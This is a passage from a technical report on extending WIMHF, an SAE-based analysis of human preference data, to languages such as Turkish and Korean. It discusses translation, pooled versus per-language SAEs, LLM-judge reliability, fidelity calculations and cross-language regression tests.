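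Translated data add to the problem. Enevoldsen and colleagues excluded machine translations from their main multilingual benchmark but allowed human ones, and they warn that some tasks copy labels from English samples to their translations. Some developers also train embedding models on translated English. Hugging Face's *mDenseOn with the mLateOn* explains that collecting data separately for each language would be expensive and uneven, and that the data would often be checked by non-native speakers who might miss subtleties. Translation is a sensible way to teach a model many languages, but the English originals contain no choice between *sen* and *siz* for the model to learn from.

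SAE features, which come from inside a language model, may capture tone better than text embeddings do. Jiang and colleagues argue that ordinary embeddings give researchers little control over which properties they compare. In one of their tests, a model answered the same questions in different tones. The researchers took the five features whose frequency differed most, and GPT-5 scored how well these matched the true difference, with an average of 0.8 out of 1. A similar test with Korean speech levels would show whether the advantage extends beyond English.

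Researchers can also test an embedding model directly by having native speakers rewrite a few hundred Turkish responses from *sen* to *siz* and change nothing else. If the embedding differences between the original and rewritten responses all point in a similar direction, the model represents the distinction. If they are also large compared with the differences between ordinary paraphrases, an SAE has a reasonable chance of learning it.

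### One SAE per language, a pooled SAE, or translation

Someone with feedback in several languages could train a separate SAE for each language, train one SAE on all the pairs together, or translate everything into English first.

Training a separate SAE for each language is closest to WIMHF's existing practice of training one for each dataset. *What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning?* trained one for each combination of model and language, using LaBSE embeddings. A Korean SAE's features can represent whatever varies most in Korean responses, including honorifics if the embeddings contain them. But with 1,536 numbers per embedding and 32 features, the SAE has about 98,000 weights, and a few thousand Korean pairs may not be enough to learn them reliably. Its list of features would also be unrelated to the English list, so researchers would have to match features by their descriptions to compare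 the two.

A pooled SAE learns one list of features for all languages, so researchers don't have to match features across languages. They can then test whether the same feature predicts choices in both Korean and English. This works only if the embeddings represent a difference similarly in both languages. If the representations differ greatly, the SAE may learn separate features for spiritual content in English and Korean, or learn only the English feature and give Korean pairs weak values on it.

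Subtracting embeddings makes it easier to pool languages than it would be with single texts. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) examined language models with transcoders, which are closely related to SAEs, and found that most of the features that activated most often were language features. An SAE trained on single responses might likewise use many of its few features to tell languages apart. In WIMHF, the language offset cancels as long as both responses are in the same language. The same study found that the features of other languages overlapped with those of English by about 77% in a model trained on 20% English text and by 84% in one trained on 90%, a rise it interprets as convergence on an English-dominated set of features. A high overlap would make pooling easier, but it could also mean that the model had lost distinctions found only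 in other languages.

The greater danger of pooling is that small languages lose the competition for features. Suppose that a dataset has 100,000 pairs, of which 2,000 are Korean, and that the SAE has one of its 32 features left to assign. In half of the Korean pairs, only one response uses honorific verb endings, which moves the embedding difference by 0.30. In 3% of all pairs, only one response recommends luxury options, which moves it by 0.20. Training minimizes squared error, so a feature's benefit is roughly the number of pairs it helps with times the square of the distance:

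honorifics: 1,000 × 0.30² = 90
luxury: 3,000 × 0.20² = 120

The SAE learns the luxury feature, although honorifics vary in half of the Korean pairs and make a bigger difference where they occur. If an SAE were trained on the Korean pairs alone, the benefit of learning honorifics would still be 90, while the benefit of learning luxury would be 2.4, with only 60 of those pairs differing in luxury.

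This arithmetic assumes that the two distinctions are independent and that a feature captures its distinction perfectly. But the same thing can happen whenever one language supplies a small share of the data. WIMHF would then produce no feature for honorifics, and a reader might conclude that Korean annotators don't care about them. A longer list of features would help, and so would drawing equal numbers of pairs from each language. *SemBridge* (2026) describes a comparable shortage in search models that represent texts by weighting the words and word fragments in a fixed vocabulary. When few of those words and fragments belong to a language, the model has too few dimensions to represent that language.

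A much longer list, such as the one Jiang and colleagues used, largely removes the competition, but it gives researchers far more features to describe and check. Jiang and colleagues planted artificial patterns in a collection of English texts, including a link between Croatian and heavy use of emojis. The SAE features revealed this link even though only ten texts in a thousand carried planted patterns.

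Translating responses into English lets the embedding model work in its strongest language and gives every dataset a shared list of features. Translation suits questions about content, such as whether people prefer practical advice. But the Turkish informal *sen* and formal *siz* both become "you", and spelling mistakes and awkward grammar may disappear. If one response was in Turkish and the other in English, translation removes that difference, even if it was the reason for the annotator's choice.

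Translation can also introduce differences. The courtesy phrase *Allah rahmet eylesin* sounds distinctly religious when translated into English, so a practical response that opens with it might get too high a value on the spiritual feature.

Combining translation with separate SAEs would be more informative than using either alone. If an honorifics feature appears in the original Korean pairs but not in the translated ones, it probably depends on the form of the language. If a feature for practical advice appears in both, it is a better candidate for comparison with English.

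### SAEs trained on one language or many

*Multilingual Steering by Design* directly tested whether an SAE benefits from multilingual training data. The researchers trained two sets of SAEs on equal amounts of Wikipedia text, one on English alone and the other on 21 languages in equal shares. These SAEs read the internal activations of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, not text embeddings. The researchers then used the SAEs' features to steer each model to answer in a chosen language, such as Russian when the prompt was in Chinese.

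The table shows the results for translation at the layers the researchers recommend. COMET is an automatic score for translation quality.

| Model and layer | Output in chosen language, multilingual SAE | Output in chosen language, English SAE | COMET, multilingual SAE | COMET, English SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, layer 14 | 54.4% | 52.2% | 73.6 | 73.2 |
| Gemma, layer 23 | 24.3% | 21.7% | 58.2 | 55.3 |
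| Llama, layer 13 | 58.2% | 62.1% | 66.3 | 60.4 |
| Llama, layer 15 | 57.0% | 60.9% | 73.3 | 71.6 |

Multilingual SAEs improved translation quality in all four cases, though often only slightly. But with Llama, the English SAEs produced the chosen language more often. In a summarization task at Llama's layer 15, they did so 44.5% of the time, compared with 30.5% for the multilingual SAEs. These results support a weaker claim than the researchers' conclusion that multilingual SAEs consistently do better on both measures.

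The researchers also tested Llama Scope, an existing set of SAEs, which produced the chosen language less than 1% of the time at these layers. They suggest that English-heavy training data and the design of the SAEs both contributed. Since their own English-only SAEs reached about 60%, the training language can't be the whole explanation.

It is unclear how much of this applies to WIMHF. The Gemma SAEs have about 16,000 features, which leaves much more room for both English and Korean distinctions than 32 features would. Steering a model into Russian also requires features that identify Russian, while WIMHF needs features that describe how two responses in the same language differ. Still, the results suggest that an SAE trained only on English can be useful in other languages, so WIMHF's English SAEs are worth trying on Turkish pairs.

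For such a trial, researchers could have a few hundred English pairs professionally translated into Turkish, embed both versions, run the same English SAE on each, and correlate each feature's values across the two languages. A high correlation for the spiritual feature would show that the embeddings represent that difference in much the same way in both languages. Researchers could run this test before collecting any choices from Turkish annotators.

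## Whether feature descriptions and LLM judges hold in other languages

Even if an English feature responds to the same difference in Turkish, it still needs a description that fits the Turkish pairs and a judge that can apply that description. The best current models judge translated text in widely spoken languages almost as accurately as English text, but the evidence on descriptions is less encouraging.

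### Three failures that can look alike

Suppose researchers apply the spiritual feature to pairs of Turkish responses to grieving users. The feature might not respond to the same content in Turkish, so its value could be zero even when only one response in a pair covers mourning rites. The description might be too broad, covering all spiritual reflections when the feature responds mostly to stock condolences. Or the judge might misread the text, for example by not recognizing that a *mevlit*, a recitation that many families hold after a death, is a religious event.

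Fidelity may not reveal that a feature often fails to respond to relevant content in another language, because WIMHF calculates fidelity only from pairs where the feature is non-zero. If 1,000 Turkish pairs differ in spiritual content and the feature is non-zero on 400 of them, WIMHF leaves the other 600 out of the calculation, and fidelity could be as high as in English. The failure would show up as a lower percentage of pairs with a non-zero value. The feature is non-zero on 27% of pairs in Community Alignment. If it were non-zero on only 11% of the same pairs translated into Turkish, it would probably be missing much of the spiritual content. In newly collected Turkish pairs, a low percentage could also mean that fewer responses differed in spiritual content.

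| Failure | Feature's value | Fidelity | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The feature does not respond | Zero where it should not be | Often unchanged | Compare its values on the same pairs in English and Turkish |
| The description is too broad | Non-zero for a narrower or different reason | Usually falls | Read pairs from across the feature's range |
| The judge misreads the text | Correct | Usually falls | Compare the judge's labels on the same pairs in both languages |

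### What happens to descriptions in Serbian

In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Sripad Karne tested whether descriptions of SAE features hold when the same content appears in another language or script. The features come from the language model Gemma-3-27B. Their descriptions come from Neuronpedia, a public directory where language models describe each feature based on the texts that activate it most strongly.

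Karne took 300 sentences from news, educational and travel texts, with professional translations into Russian and Serbian. Serbian has two alphabets, and fixed rules convert one into the other. The word for mice, for example, is *мишеви* in Cyrillic and *miševi* in Latin. Karne could therefore change the script while keeping the language, wording and meaning the same. Translating between English and Turkish, by contrast, may shift the meaning or make the text sound less natural. Karne also paired each sentence with a reworded version, which native speakers checked, and an unrelated sentence of similar length.

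Karne first measured feature overlap, which is the number of features active on both texts divided by the number active on either. The overlap between an English sentence and a reworded Russian version averaged 0.39 across the model's layers, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences. A text activates about 22 features at layer 31, so an overlap of 0.39 there would mean the two texts share about 12 features, and 0.13 would mean about 5. When only the script of a Serbian sentence was changed, the overlap was 0.73. Many features therefore respond to meaning across languages.

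To test the descriptions, Karne selected features whose descriptions named a topic or meaning and that were active on both the English original and the reworded Russian version of a sentence. A feature "misses" another version of the sentence if it is inactive on that version.

| Layer | Reworded English | Original Russian | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic | Cyrillic ÷ Latin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
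| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 1.02 |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% | 1.11 |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 1.17 |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 1.35 |

At layer 53, features missed 7.3% of reworded sentences in English and 30.1% in Serbian, averaged over its two scripts. The Serbian rate was about four times the English rate but only twice the Russian rate. The study's design also put Serbian at a disadvantage, because Karne chose features already active in English and Russian. At that layer, the same features did not activate on about 95% of unrelated sentences, so even in Serbian they responded to the right content most of the time.

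The comparison between scripts avoids the selection problem, since Karne used neither Serbian version to choose features. Features missed Cyrillic sentences 1.35 times as often as Latin ones at layer 53, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.23 to 1.48. Meaning can't explain that gap, and training data is a likelier reason. Karne cites estimates that Serbian makes up less than 0.3% of web pages and that about 70% of Serbian text online is in the Latin alphabet. Gemma also splits Cyrillic words into slightly more fragments, but this difference explained only about 3% of the variation in feature overlap between scripts, and the check didn't cover misses.

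The problem was worse in a smaller model, Gemma-3-1B. In the deepest layer Karne tested, features missed 53.8% of Serbian sentences, compared with 5.9% of reworded English ones.

Karne also read 60 of the larger model's misses by hand, which helps separate unresponsive features from poor descriptions. The description fit the feature's most activating texts at least partly in 92% of cases, but the described concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the missed sentences. A feature described as "mice" missed the Cyrillic version of a sentence about four-month-old mice, which is a clear failure to respond. Another, described as "emergency preparedness", missed the Cyrillic version of a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands. That feature was active on the English and Russian versions, so it must respond to something that its description leaves out.

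The 58% is a rough figure, because Karne made these judgments alone and knew which script each feature had missed. Still, it suggests that many apparent failures across languages come from descriptions that were already incomplete in English. WIMHF's descriptions could have the same weakness, because GPT-5 writes them from a handful of the strongest pairs and is told to give one concise concept that fits them all. That concept may not fit more typical pairs.

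It is less clear how far the miss rates apply to WIMHF. Its SAEs work on differences between text embeddings and use only 32 features for a whole dataset, so each feature is probably broader than one of the 16,384 per layer that Karne drew on. Broad features may carry over better. Karne's study also covers only three languages, two of them Slavic, and did not examine whether a related feature became active when the expected one didn't. Most importantly, WIMHF normally learns and describes new features for each dataset, so using it on Turkish data would not depend on an English description carrying over. Karne's results are therefore most relevant to anyone who reuses English features and their descriptions.

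### How accurately models judge text outside English

*M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of this ability. It consists of about 2,870 English preference pairs from the RewardBench benchmark, translated into 23 languages with Google Translate. A model passes an item if it picks the response that people preferred in English.

The researchers tested 25 models. Those that judge by writing out an answer, as WIMHF's judge does, scored an average of 3 points lower in other languages than in English. Other types of reward model lost more than 8 points. The losses were often larger for open-ended conversation than for problems with a correct answer. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, lost 11.6 points on difficult chat pairs and 2.9 on reasoning. WIMHF removes questions with correct answers from its data, so its judge would work mostly on open-ended conversation.

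Newer models have almost closed the gap with English on this test. The best model in 2024, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 83.5%. *CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) reports 90.8% for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model. In *MR3*, Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025) trained judges on data in 72 languages and compared them with existing models on four benchmarks. MM-Eval covers 18 languages, and IndoPref covers Indonesian.

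| Model | RewardBench (English) | M-RewardBench | MM-Eval | IndoPref |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mR3-Qwen3-14B | 90.8% | 89.2% | 86.1% | 74.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 90.3% | 89.1% | 85.0% | 72.2% |
| Nemotron-Multilingual-49B | 89.6% | 89.0% | 76.3% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 88.0% | 84.5% | 80.1% | 68.8% |

GPT-OSS-120B scores only about one point lower on average in other languages than in English. Nemotron-Multilingual does equally well on M-RewardBench but falls well behind on MM-Eval. MM-Eval doesn't use the same items in every language, so its lower scores may partly reflect harder questions. Even so, a high score on translated English pairs doesn't guarantee a high score on other multilingual material.

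M-RewardBench is also limited by its languages, which include Turkish, Korean and Arabic but none from sub-Saharan Africa, and by its correct answers, which come from English. When native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish judged a sample of the translated pairs, they agreed with the original labels 80–87% of the time. In most of the disagreements, the annotator preferred a helpful but harmful response to a refusal. Gureja and colleagues treated these as annotation errors, and agreement rose to 94–98% after they conferred with the annotators and refined the data. That makes sense for a safety test, but it means the benchmark measures how well models apply the original English standard in other languages. The researchers acknowledge that it doesn't explicitly test cultural preferences.

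WIMHF also gives its judge a different task. In M-RewardBench, the judge picks the better response, which it can often do from the content alone. A WIMHF judge might have to decide which of two Korean responses is more deferential when both give the same advice and differ only in their verb endings. None of these scores measures how well a model makes that distinction.

The choice of judge can affect results even among models that do fairly well. Zhang and colleagues trained a small multilingual model on preference pairs made from its own responses, then used two LLM judges to compare it with the original. Qwen3.6 favored the trained model in all seven languages tested, with win rates from 55.5% in English to 66.3% in Dutch. Magistral Small, which scored 78.9% on M-RewardBench, gave a Dutch win rate of 53.7% and favored the original model in English and Danish. Since the judges disagreed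 in English too, such disagreements in other languages may not come from the language.

### Whether a judge gives the same verdict in every language

An LLM judge might be fairly accurate on average but still change its verdict when the same text appears in another language. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested five models on matching texts in 25 languages. They showed the models only correct reference answers, so a perfect judge would have accepted every one in every language. Their measure of consistency, Fleiss' kappa, averaged about 0.3, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They concluded that language models were not yet reliable judges of multilingual text.

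That average makes the judges look worse than they were. Kappa is

κ = (P − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

where P is the share of cases in which the verdicts in two languages agree, and P_e is the share expected by chance. GPT-3.5 accepted 97.67% of answers in a question-answering task, with a kappa of 0.14. If the verdicts in different languages were independent, they would still agree in 0.9767² + 0.0233² ≈ 95.4% of cases. Solving for P gives actual agreement of about 96%. GPT-4o had the highest kappa in the study, 0.54, when it judged summaries. It accepted only 65.6% of them, and the same calculation gives agreement of about 79%. The judge with the much lower kappa was therefore both more accurate and more consistent in the ordinary sense.

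GPT-4o rejected a third of the correct summaries, which is more worrying than the kappa values. Fu and Liu also found that verdicts in European languages such as Spanish and German matched the English ones more closely than verdicts in Telugu did. Neither multilingual training nor a larger model reliably made verdicts more consistent across languages. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

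Accuracy and consistency can also move in opposite directions. In *When Languages Disagree* (2026), one variant of a multilingual judge raised accuracy on a set of exam questions from 56.2% to 58.5%, while consistency, measured by kappa, fell from 0.55 to 0.50. A judge used to calculate fidelity for Turkish data needs to be accurate in Turkish, even if it would have decided differently in English. Consistency matters when researchers compare fidelity between languages, because a lower score in Turkish may only mean that the judge is weaker in Turkish.

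Some evidence suggests that accuracy within a language is easier to achieve. Zhang and colleagues used a reward model built on a multilingual language model but trained only on English preference data. They used it only to rank responses within the same language. Models trained on those rankings beat the originals in 28 of 30 comparisons across 15 languages, according to LLM judges.

Researchers often use such judges without checking them in each language. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) surveyed a large archive of language-technology papers. Of 650 that mentioned LLM judges, 33 used them to assess text in multilingual or low-resource settings. The survey found inconsistent results and a tendency to trust the judges too much. Only one of the 33 papers combined the verdicts of several judges. WIMHF also relies on a single judge, GPT-5 mini,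 so it would be sensible to add a second for Turkish or Korean data.

### How a weak judge changes fidelity

With 300 pairs, WIMHF's cutoff for fidelity is about 0.18, and the mean in English was 0.33. To see how much room this leaves for a weaker judge, let z be the feature's value, T the label a careful Turkish reader would give, and A the judge's label. If the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the feature's value once the correct label is known, then approximately

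fidelity = corr(z, T) × corr(T, A)

The correlation between z and T measures how well the description fits the feature, and the correlation between T and A measures how well the judge applies the description. Suppose that the description fits equally well in both languages, but that corr(T, A) is 0.90 in English and 0.45 in Turkish. A feature with a fidelity of 0.33 in English would then have

0.33 × 0.45 / 0.90 = 0.165

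in Turkish, which is below the cutoff. Because 300 pairs are only a sample, the measured fidelity would vary around 0.165, and a single description would still pass about 38% of the time. Otherwise WIMHF would discard the feature before looking at the annotators' choices. A strong preference could thus disappear from the results because the judge reads Turkish badly.

A judge would have to be quite poor for this to happen to an average feature. If exactly one response in every pair shows the feature, and it is A as often as B, a judge that is right in a share *a* of pairs has a correlation of 2*a* − 1 with the correct labels. Correlations of 0.90 and 0.45 therefore correspond to accuracies of 95% and 72.5%. GPT-OSS-120B scores 90.3% on the English benchmark and 89.1% on the multilingual one, which would imply correlations of 0.81 and 0.78. Fidelity would then fall only from 0.33 to 0.32.

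In Turkish or Korean, judge noise probably wouldn't remove many features that describe differences in content. Features close to the cutoff are more likely to be lost, since a fidelity of 0.20 would only have to fall by a tenth to miss it. Larger losses are more likely in languages with little text online, and perhaps for features that depend on politeness or dialect.

Judging more pairs helps if the mistakes are random. With 1,000 pairs instead of 300, the cutoff falls to about 0.10, and a feature with a true correlation of 0.165 would pass about 98% of the time. Researchers could also run the regression on discarded features, since it doesn't use feature descriptions. If a discarded feature predicts choices well, a Turkish speaker should read its pairs.

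The judge's mistakes can also raise fidelity. Suppose the feature responds to *Allah rahmet eylesin*, and a judge with a weak grasp of Turkish labels every use of this courtesy phrase as a spiritual reflection. These labels will closely follow the feature's values, and the description will pass. A better judge would give lower fidelity and expose the poor description. More pairs wouldn't fix this, and neither would a second judge that misreads the phrase in the same way.

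### Whether to describe features in the target language

Anugraha and colleagues also tested whether judges do better with instructions in English or in the language of the text. The judges received instructions and a rubric (a list of criteria) and reasoned in writing before giving a verdict. They were most accurate when the instructions, rubric and reasoning were all in English, and nearly as accurate when only the reasoning was in English. They were least accurate when everything was in the language of the text, although training improved this option the most. After training, judges working entirely in that language did better than the untrained models did in English.

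Native speakers rated the factual correctness of the reasoning in the training data on a scale from 1 to 3. Reasoning written in English averaged 2.97, reasoning written directly in the target language averaged 2.87, and reasoning translated from English averaged 2.78. The differences are small, but the directly written reasoning scored higher than the translated reasoning.

These results support giving the judge its general instructions in English. They are weaker evidence for writing the feature descriptions in English, because the study's rubrics began in English and so contained only distinctions that English can express. For example, a feature might separate two polite styles of Korean, one with verbs ending in *-yo* and a more formal one with verbs ending in *-seumnida*. An English description such as "uses polite language" would fit both responses, and a judge might reasonably answer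 that neither shows the feature more. A description in Korean could use the ordinary names of the two styles, and one in English could work if it quoted the endings.

WIMHF makes this easy to test because it already chooses among five candidate descriptions for each feature. Researchers could add five written in Korean and have the judge score all ten on the same pairs. With more candidates, one is more likely to pass by chance, so the significance test should be stricter. Correcting for all 320 descriptions would raise the cutoff from 0.18 to about 0.22. An English candidate could still win only because the judge follows English better, so a Korean speaker should compare the best candidate in each language before researchers discard either.

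## Whether a feature affects choices in the same way in another language

Even if a feature and its description carry over from English to Turkish, annotators may react to it in opposite ways, for example by rejecting spiritual responses in English and choosing them in Turkish. Researchers can test for such a difference with a small change to WIMHF's regression. The closest existing study, which measured correct answers instead of preferences, found that most effects have the same direction across languages but a few reverse.

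### Testing for a difference between languages

Let t be 1 if a pair is in Turkish and 0 if it is in English. The regression becomes

Pr(annotator chose A) = σ(α + β·z + δ·t·z + γ·ℓ + λ·t·ℓ)

As before, z is the feature's value and ℓ is the difference in length. The feature's effect is β in English and β + δ in Turkish, and δ·t·z is called an interaction. The last term lets the effect of length differ between the languages. The formula doesn't need a term for t alone because both responses are in the same language and their order is random, so the language by itself cannot favor response A.

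Leaving out the interaction can hide a preference. Suppose that a feature for an informal tone has an effect of +0.4 in English and −0.1 in other languages, and that 1,000 of 3,000 pairs are in English. A regression that ignores language gives roughly the weighted average:

(1/3) × 0.4 + (2/3) × (−0.1) ≈ 0.07

At z = 1, response A has a 60% chance of winning in English and a 48% chance in other languages, but the pooled regression predicts 52% for every language.

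For a standardized feature with a modest effect, the standard error of the coefficient is about 2/√n, where n is the number of pairs. With 3,000 pairs this is 0.037, so the 95% confidence interval for the pooled effect runs from about −0.005 to 0.14. Because the interval includes zero, WIMHF would find no significant preference. The interaction would be −0.5 with a standard error of 0.077, which is strong evidence that the feature's effect differs between the languages.

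Fitting each language separately and checking where the feature is significant can also mislead, because the same effect is less likely to reach significance in a smaller dataset. An effect of 0.15 in both languages would be significant with 5,000 English pairs but not with 400 Korean ones.

Movva and colleagues ran a version of the interaction test on groups of annotators in Community Alignment. They fitted the regression with and without a separate offset for each group, then checked whether the offsets improved the fit more than chance would. The effects of five features varied by country, including one for environmental sustainability and one for traditional, cautious choices that respect authority. These annotators all judged conversations in English, so effects can differ between countries even when the language is the same. However, the annotators wrote their own prompts, which may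 also have differed by country. The spiritual feature was not among the five, but its effect varied with annotators' politics and education.

### Features of reasoning in ten languages

In *What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat applied such a test to the reasoning that models write out before answering math problems. They gave four models 250 middle-school problems and 60 competition problems in ten languages. They measured 16 features of the reasoning, such as its similarity to the English version and the share of steps that check earlier work.

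For each language, the researchers standardized a feature and fitted a logistic regression that predicted whether the final answer was correct. They reported the predicted accuracy at one standard deviation above the feature's average minus the predicted accuracy at one standard deviation below. They also pooled all the languages and used an interaction term to test whether the feature's association with correctness differed between English and the other languages.

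Most features had effects in the same direction in English and other languages. Steps that performed calculations or combined intermediate results were generally associated with correct answers, and steps that expressed confusion with wrong ones. The clearest exception on the easier problems was self-checking, which was associated with higher accuracy in English but lower accuracy in Swahili and Telugu. This reversal appeared when the researchers fitted a model to each language separately. Their interaction test compares English with the nine other languages combined, so opposite effects among those nine can cancel out.

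One pair of examples suggests why the effect of self-checking reversed. The model had to work out how many DVDs a seller sold if three customers bought one each, two bought two each and three bought none. In English, it confirmed that the groups added up to eight customers and correctly answered seven. In Swahili, it kept returning to points it had already settled and answered ten. Both behaviors count as self-checking, although the second is closer to getting stuck. A feature for informal tone might likewise pick up friendliness in English and careless grammar in Turkish. It would then affect choices in opposite ways even if annotators in both languages had the same tastes.

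Effect sizes are also hard to compare across languages when accuracy differs greatly. One of the Qwen3 models solved 98.8% of the easier problems in English and 37.2% in Swahili. If a feature had a coefficient of 0.4 in both languages, raising it from one standard deviation below average to one above would increase accuracy by about 1 percentage point in English and 18 in Swahili. This may help explain why none of the features had much effect in English on these problems. Preference data mostly don't have this limitation, because response A wins about half the time in every language when the order of the responses is random.

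Ki and colleagues also trained SAEs on the reasoning in each language. In English, accuracy was 24 points higher when the model questioned and reconsidered its interpretation of a problem. In Bengali, it was 39 points lower when the model questioned the problem statement for contradictions. Checking can also go with higher accuracy outside English, as a feature for checking earlier calculations did in Chinese on the competition problems. These features come from different SAEs, and the researchers chose examples that overlapped little across languages, which makes the differences between languages look larger.

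A math problem has the same answer in Swahili as in English, so the standard for success in this study is the same across languages. Annotators' standards can differ between languages, so a feature's effect on their preferences could reverse for that reason too. The study therefore makes reversals in preference data more plausible, but it doesn't measure how common they are.

### Opposite effects within English

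Preferences can reverse even when the language stays the same. To compare datasets that each had their own SAE, Movva and colleagues chose 12 fairly general feature descriptions and had GPT-5 mini label 10,000 pairs from each dataset. They then calculated each description's win-rate change. The table combines some of these results with others from the datasets' own features.

| Feature | Annotators or users tend to favor it | Annotators or users tend to reject it |
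|---|---|---|
| Flippant jokes in place of advice | Reddit, Arena | HH-RLHF |
| Informal tone | Reddit, Arena | PRISM |
| Critical stance that stresses harms | Reddit | Community Alignment |
| Refusing harmful requests | HH-RLHF | Arena |

Refusals have large, opposite effects on win rate in HH-RLHF and Arena. In HH-RLHF, engaging with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowers a response's win rate by 14 points, while in Arena, refusing a request lowers it by 31 points.

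If HH-RLHF had been in Japanese, a researcher might have concluded that Japanese speakers dislike jokes and value refusals. A gap between a Japanese dataset and an English one can be evidence about language only if it is larger than the gaps between English datasets. A better comparison would use the same website, instructions and response models in both languages, with prompts translated in both directions.

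Across the English datasets, people consistently preferred direct, relevant answers and favored structured formatting over plain paragraphs. Both preferences are good candidates for transfer to other languages, where there is some evidence on formatting.

### Formatting preferences in French

Compar:IA is a French government website where visitors compare responses from two anonymous models. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analyzed 137,293 votes on French conversations. Responses with more bold text won more often. One standard deviation more bold text was associated with 19.0% higher odds of winning when the researchers controlled for other formatting and for which models wrote the responses. This fell to 11.0% when they also controlled for length, vocabulary and sentence structure. For two otherwise equal responses, 11% higher odds would raise the chance of winning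 from 50% to about 52.6%.

The French result for bold text has the same direction as the preference for formatting in Arena, where headings, lists and bold text together raise the win rate by 19 points. The sizes of the effects aren't comparable, because WIMHF compares positive with negative values of a broad feature, while the French study estimates the effect of one standard deviation of bold text alone. Even studies that use similar methods can differ in scale. Zilinskas and colleagues warn that their coefficients can't be compared directly with those from an earlier analysis of Arena, because they standardized raw differences between responses and the earlier analysis standardized relative ones.

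The results from HelpSteer3-Preference are more mixed. Wang and colleagues found that preferred responses were only 3.6% longer than rejected ones in its multilingual part, compared with 8.7% to 19.4% in its other parts. The gap in list items was also smaller there, but the gaps in headings and bold text were larger. These are simple averages, and the tasks differ between the parts, but they suggest that researchers should not treat length, lists and bold text as a single formatting preference that is stronger or weaker outside English.

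### What can distort a comparison between languages

A feature can appear to have opposite effects in two languages when only the mix of tasks differs. In the French data, code blocks had almost no overall effect (+0.8% odds), but an increase of one standard deviation in code blocks was associated with 13.1% higher odds on coding tasks and 6.1% lower odds on writing tasks. Suppose these effects are the same in two languages, but 60% of the prompts in one language and 20% in the other are about coding, and the rest are about writing. Averaging the coefficients, weighted by these shares, gives about 5% higher odds in the first language and 3% lower odds in the second. The French estimates by task are exploratory, because Zilinskas and colleagues sorted the prompts with keyword rules and did not validate the results.

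A feature's effect can also vary with the stage of the conversation. In the fullest French model, bold text raised the odds by 15.8% when people voted after one message but by only 3.1% when they voted after several. People decided for themselves whether to continue, so longer conversations did not necessarily cause the difference. A comparison between languages should still match or control for conversation length.

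In the fullest statistical model of the French data, the effect of bold text was 11.0% with controls for which language model wrote each response and 29.1% without them. Language models that often use bold text tend to win for other reasons too. WIMHF's regression has no such control. If the language models that use the most bold text write excellent French but poor Swahili, bold text could seem to help in French and hurt in Swahili, even if readers don't care about it in either language.

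A pooled regression with one length coefficient assumes that an extra word carries the same amount of meaning in every language, which is wrong for Turkish and Chinese. Counting characters or tokens instead doesn't solve this, because they also carry different amounts of meaning in different languages. It is safer to standardize length within each language and let its effect vary, as the term λ·t·ℓ does.

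A feature's effect can also vary within a language. In French, a difference of one standard deviation in length went with 44.6% higher odds of being chosen among shorter responses, but only 6.3% among longer ones. If Turkish responses in a dataset are typically shorter than English ones, Turkish readers may seem to care more about length for that reason alone.

Ki and colleagues standardized features within each language, so each feature has a standard deviation of 1 in every language. Researchers could instead use one scale for all languages. The choice matters if, for example, the spiritual feature varies half as much in Turkish as in English.

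Turkish responses may actually differ less in spiritual content. If annotators in both languages react equally strongly to a given difference, a shared scale gives equal coefficients, while standardizing within each language halves the Turkish coefficient. Alternatively, the embedding model may register the same differences half as strongly in Turkish. Standardizing within each language then gives equal coefficients, while a shared scale doubles the Turkish coefficient. Comparing the same pairs in translation would help show which explanation is right. The choice of scale doesn't change whether an effect is positive or negative, so a reversal is easier to interpret than a difference in size.

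Labels from an LLM judge use the same scale of −1, 0 and +1 in every language, but if the judge makes more mistakes in Turkish, the Turkish effect will usually look weaker.

**Sample size.** The standard error of the interaction is approximately

2 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of pairs in the two languages. With 100,000 English pairs and 1,000 Korean ones, it is 0.064. After a Bonferroni correction for 32 features, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.25. That is nearly as large as the spiritual feature's whole effect in Community Alignment, −0.26. A Korean effect of half that size would probably go undetected as a difference from English. Collecting more English pairs would barely help, while collecting 4,000 Korean pairs would cut the detectable difference to about 0.13.

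The detectable difference also depends on the number of annotators. Movva and colleagues estimated that the spiritual feature's effect varies between annotators with a standard deviation of 0.21. If only ten people supplied the 1,000 Korean pairs and the effect varied as much between them, the standard error would rise from 0.064 to about 0.09, and the detectable difference from 0.25 to about 0.37. Ten people may also differ from other Koreans because of how the researchers recruited them. The Compar:IA data contain no user identifiers, so Zilinskas and colleagues could not check how much repeated votes by the same person affected their results.

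### Reward models trained in one language and used in another

Reward models offer indirect evidence about whether preferences transfer between languages. If a model trained on English choices can identify good responses in Korean, at least some of what it learned must apply to Korean.

In *Reuse Your Rewards* (2024), Wu, Balashankar and colleagues trained a reward model in one language and used it to improve a language model in another. They tested this on summaries and open-ended dialogue, with both reinforcement learning and a simpler method that keeps the highest-scoring of several responses. Human judges found substantial and consistent improvements over responses produced without the reward model.

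In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) machine-translated 86,000 English preference pairs into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. They trained reward models on the English data and on each translation, then tested them on translated items from RewardBench. In all four languages, the English-trained models had higher average accuracy than the models trained in the target language, with both of the language models they started from. The table shows the difference in percentage points for the reward models based on Llama-3.2-3B.

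| Test language | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average | Average without reasoning |
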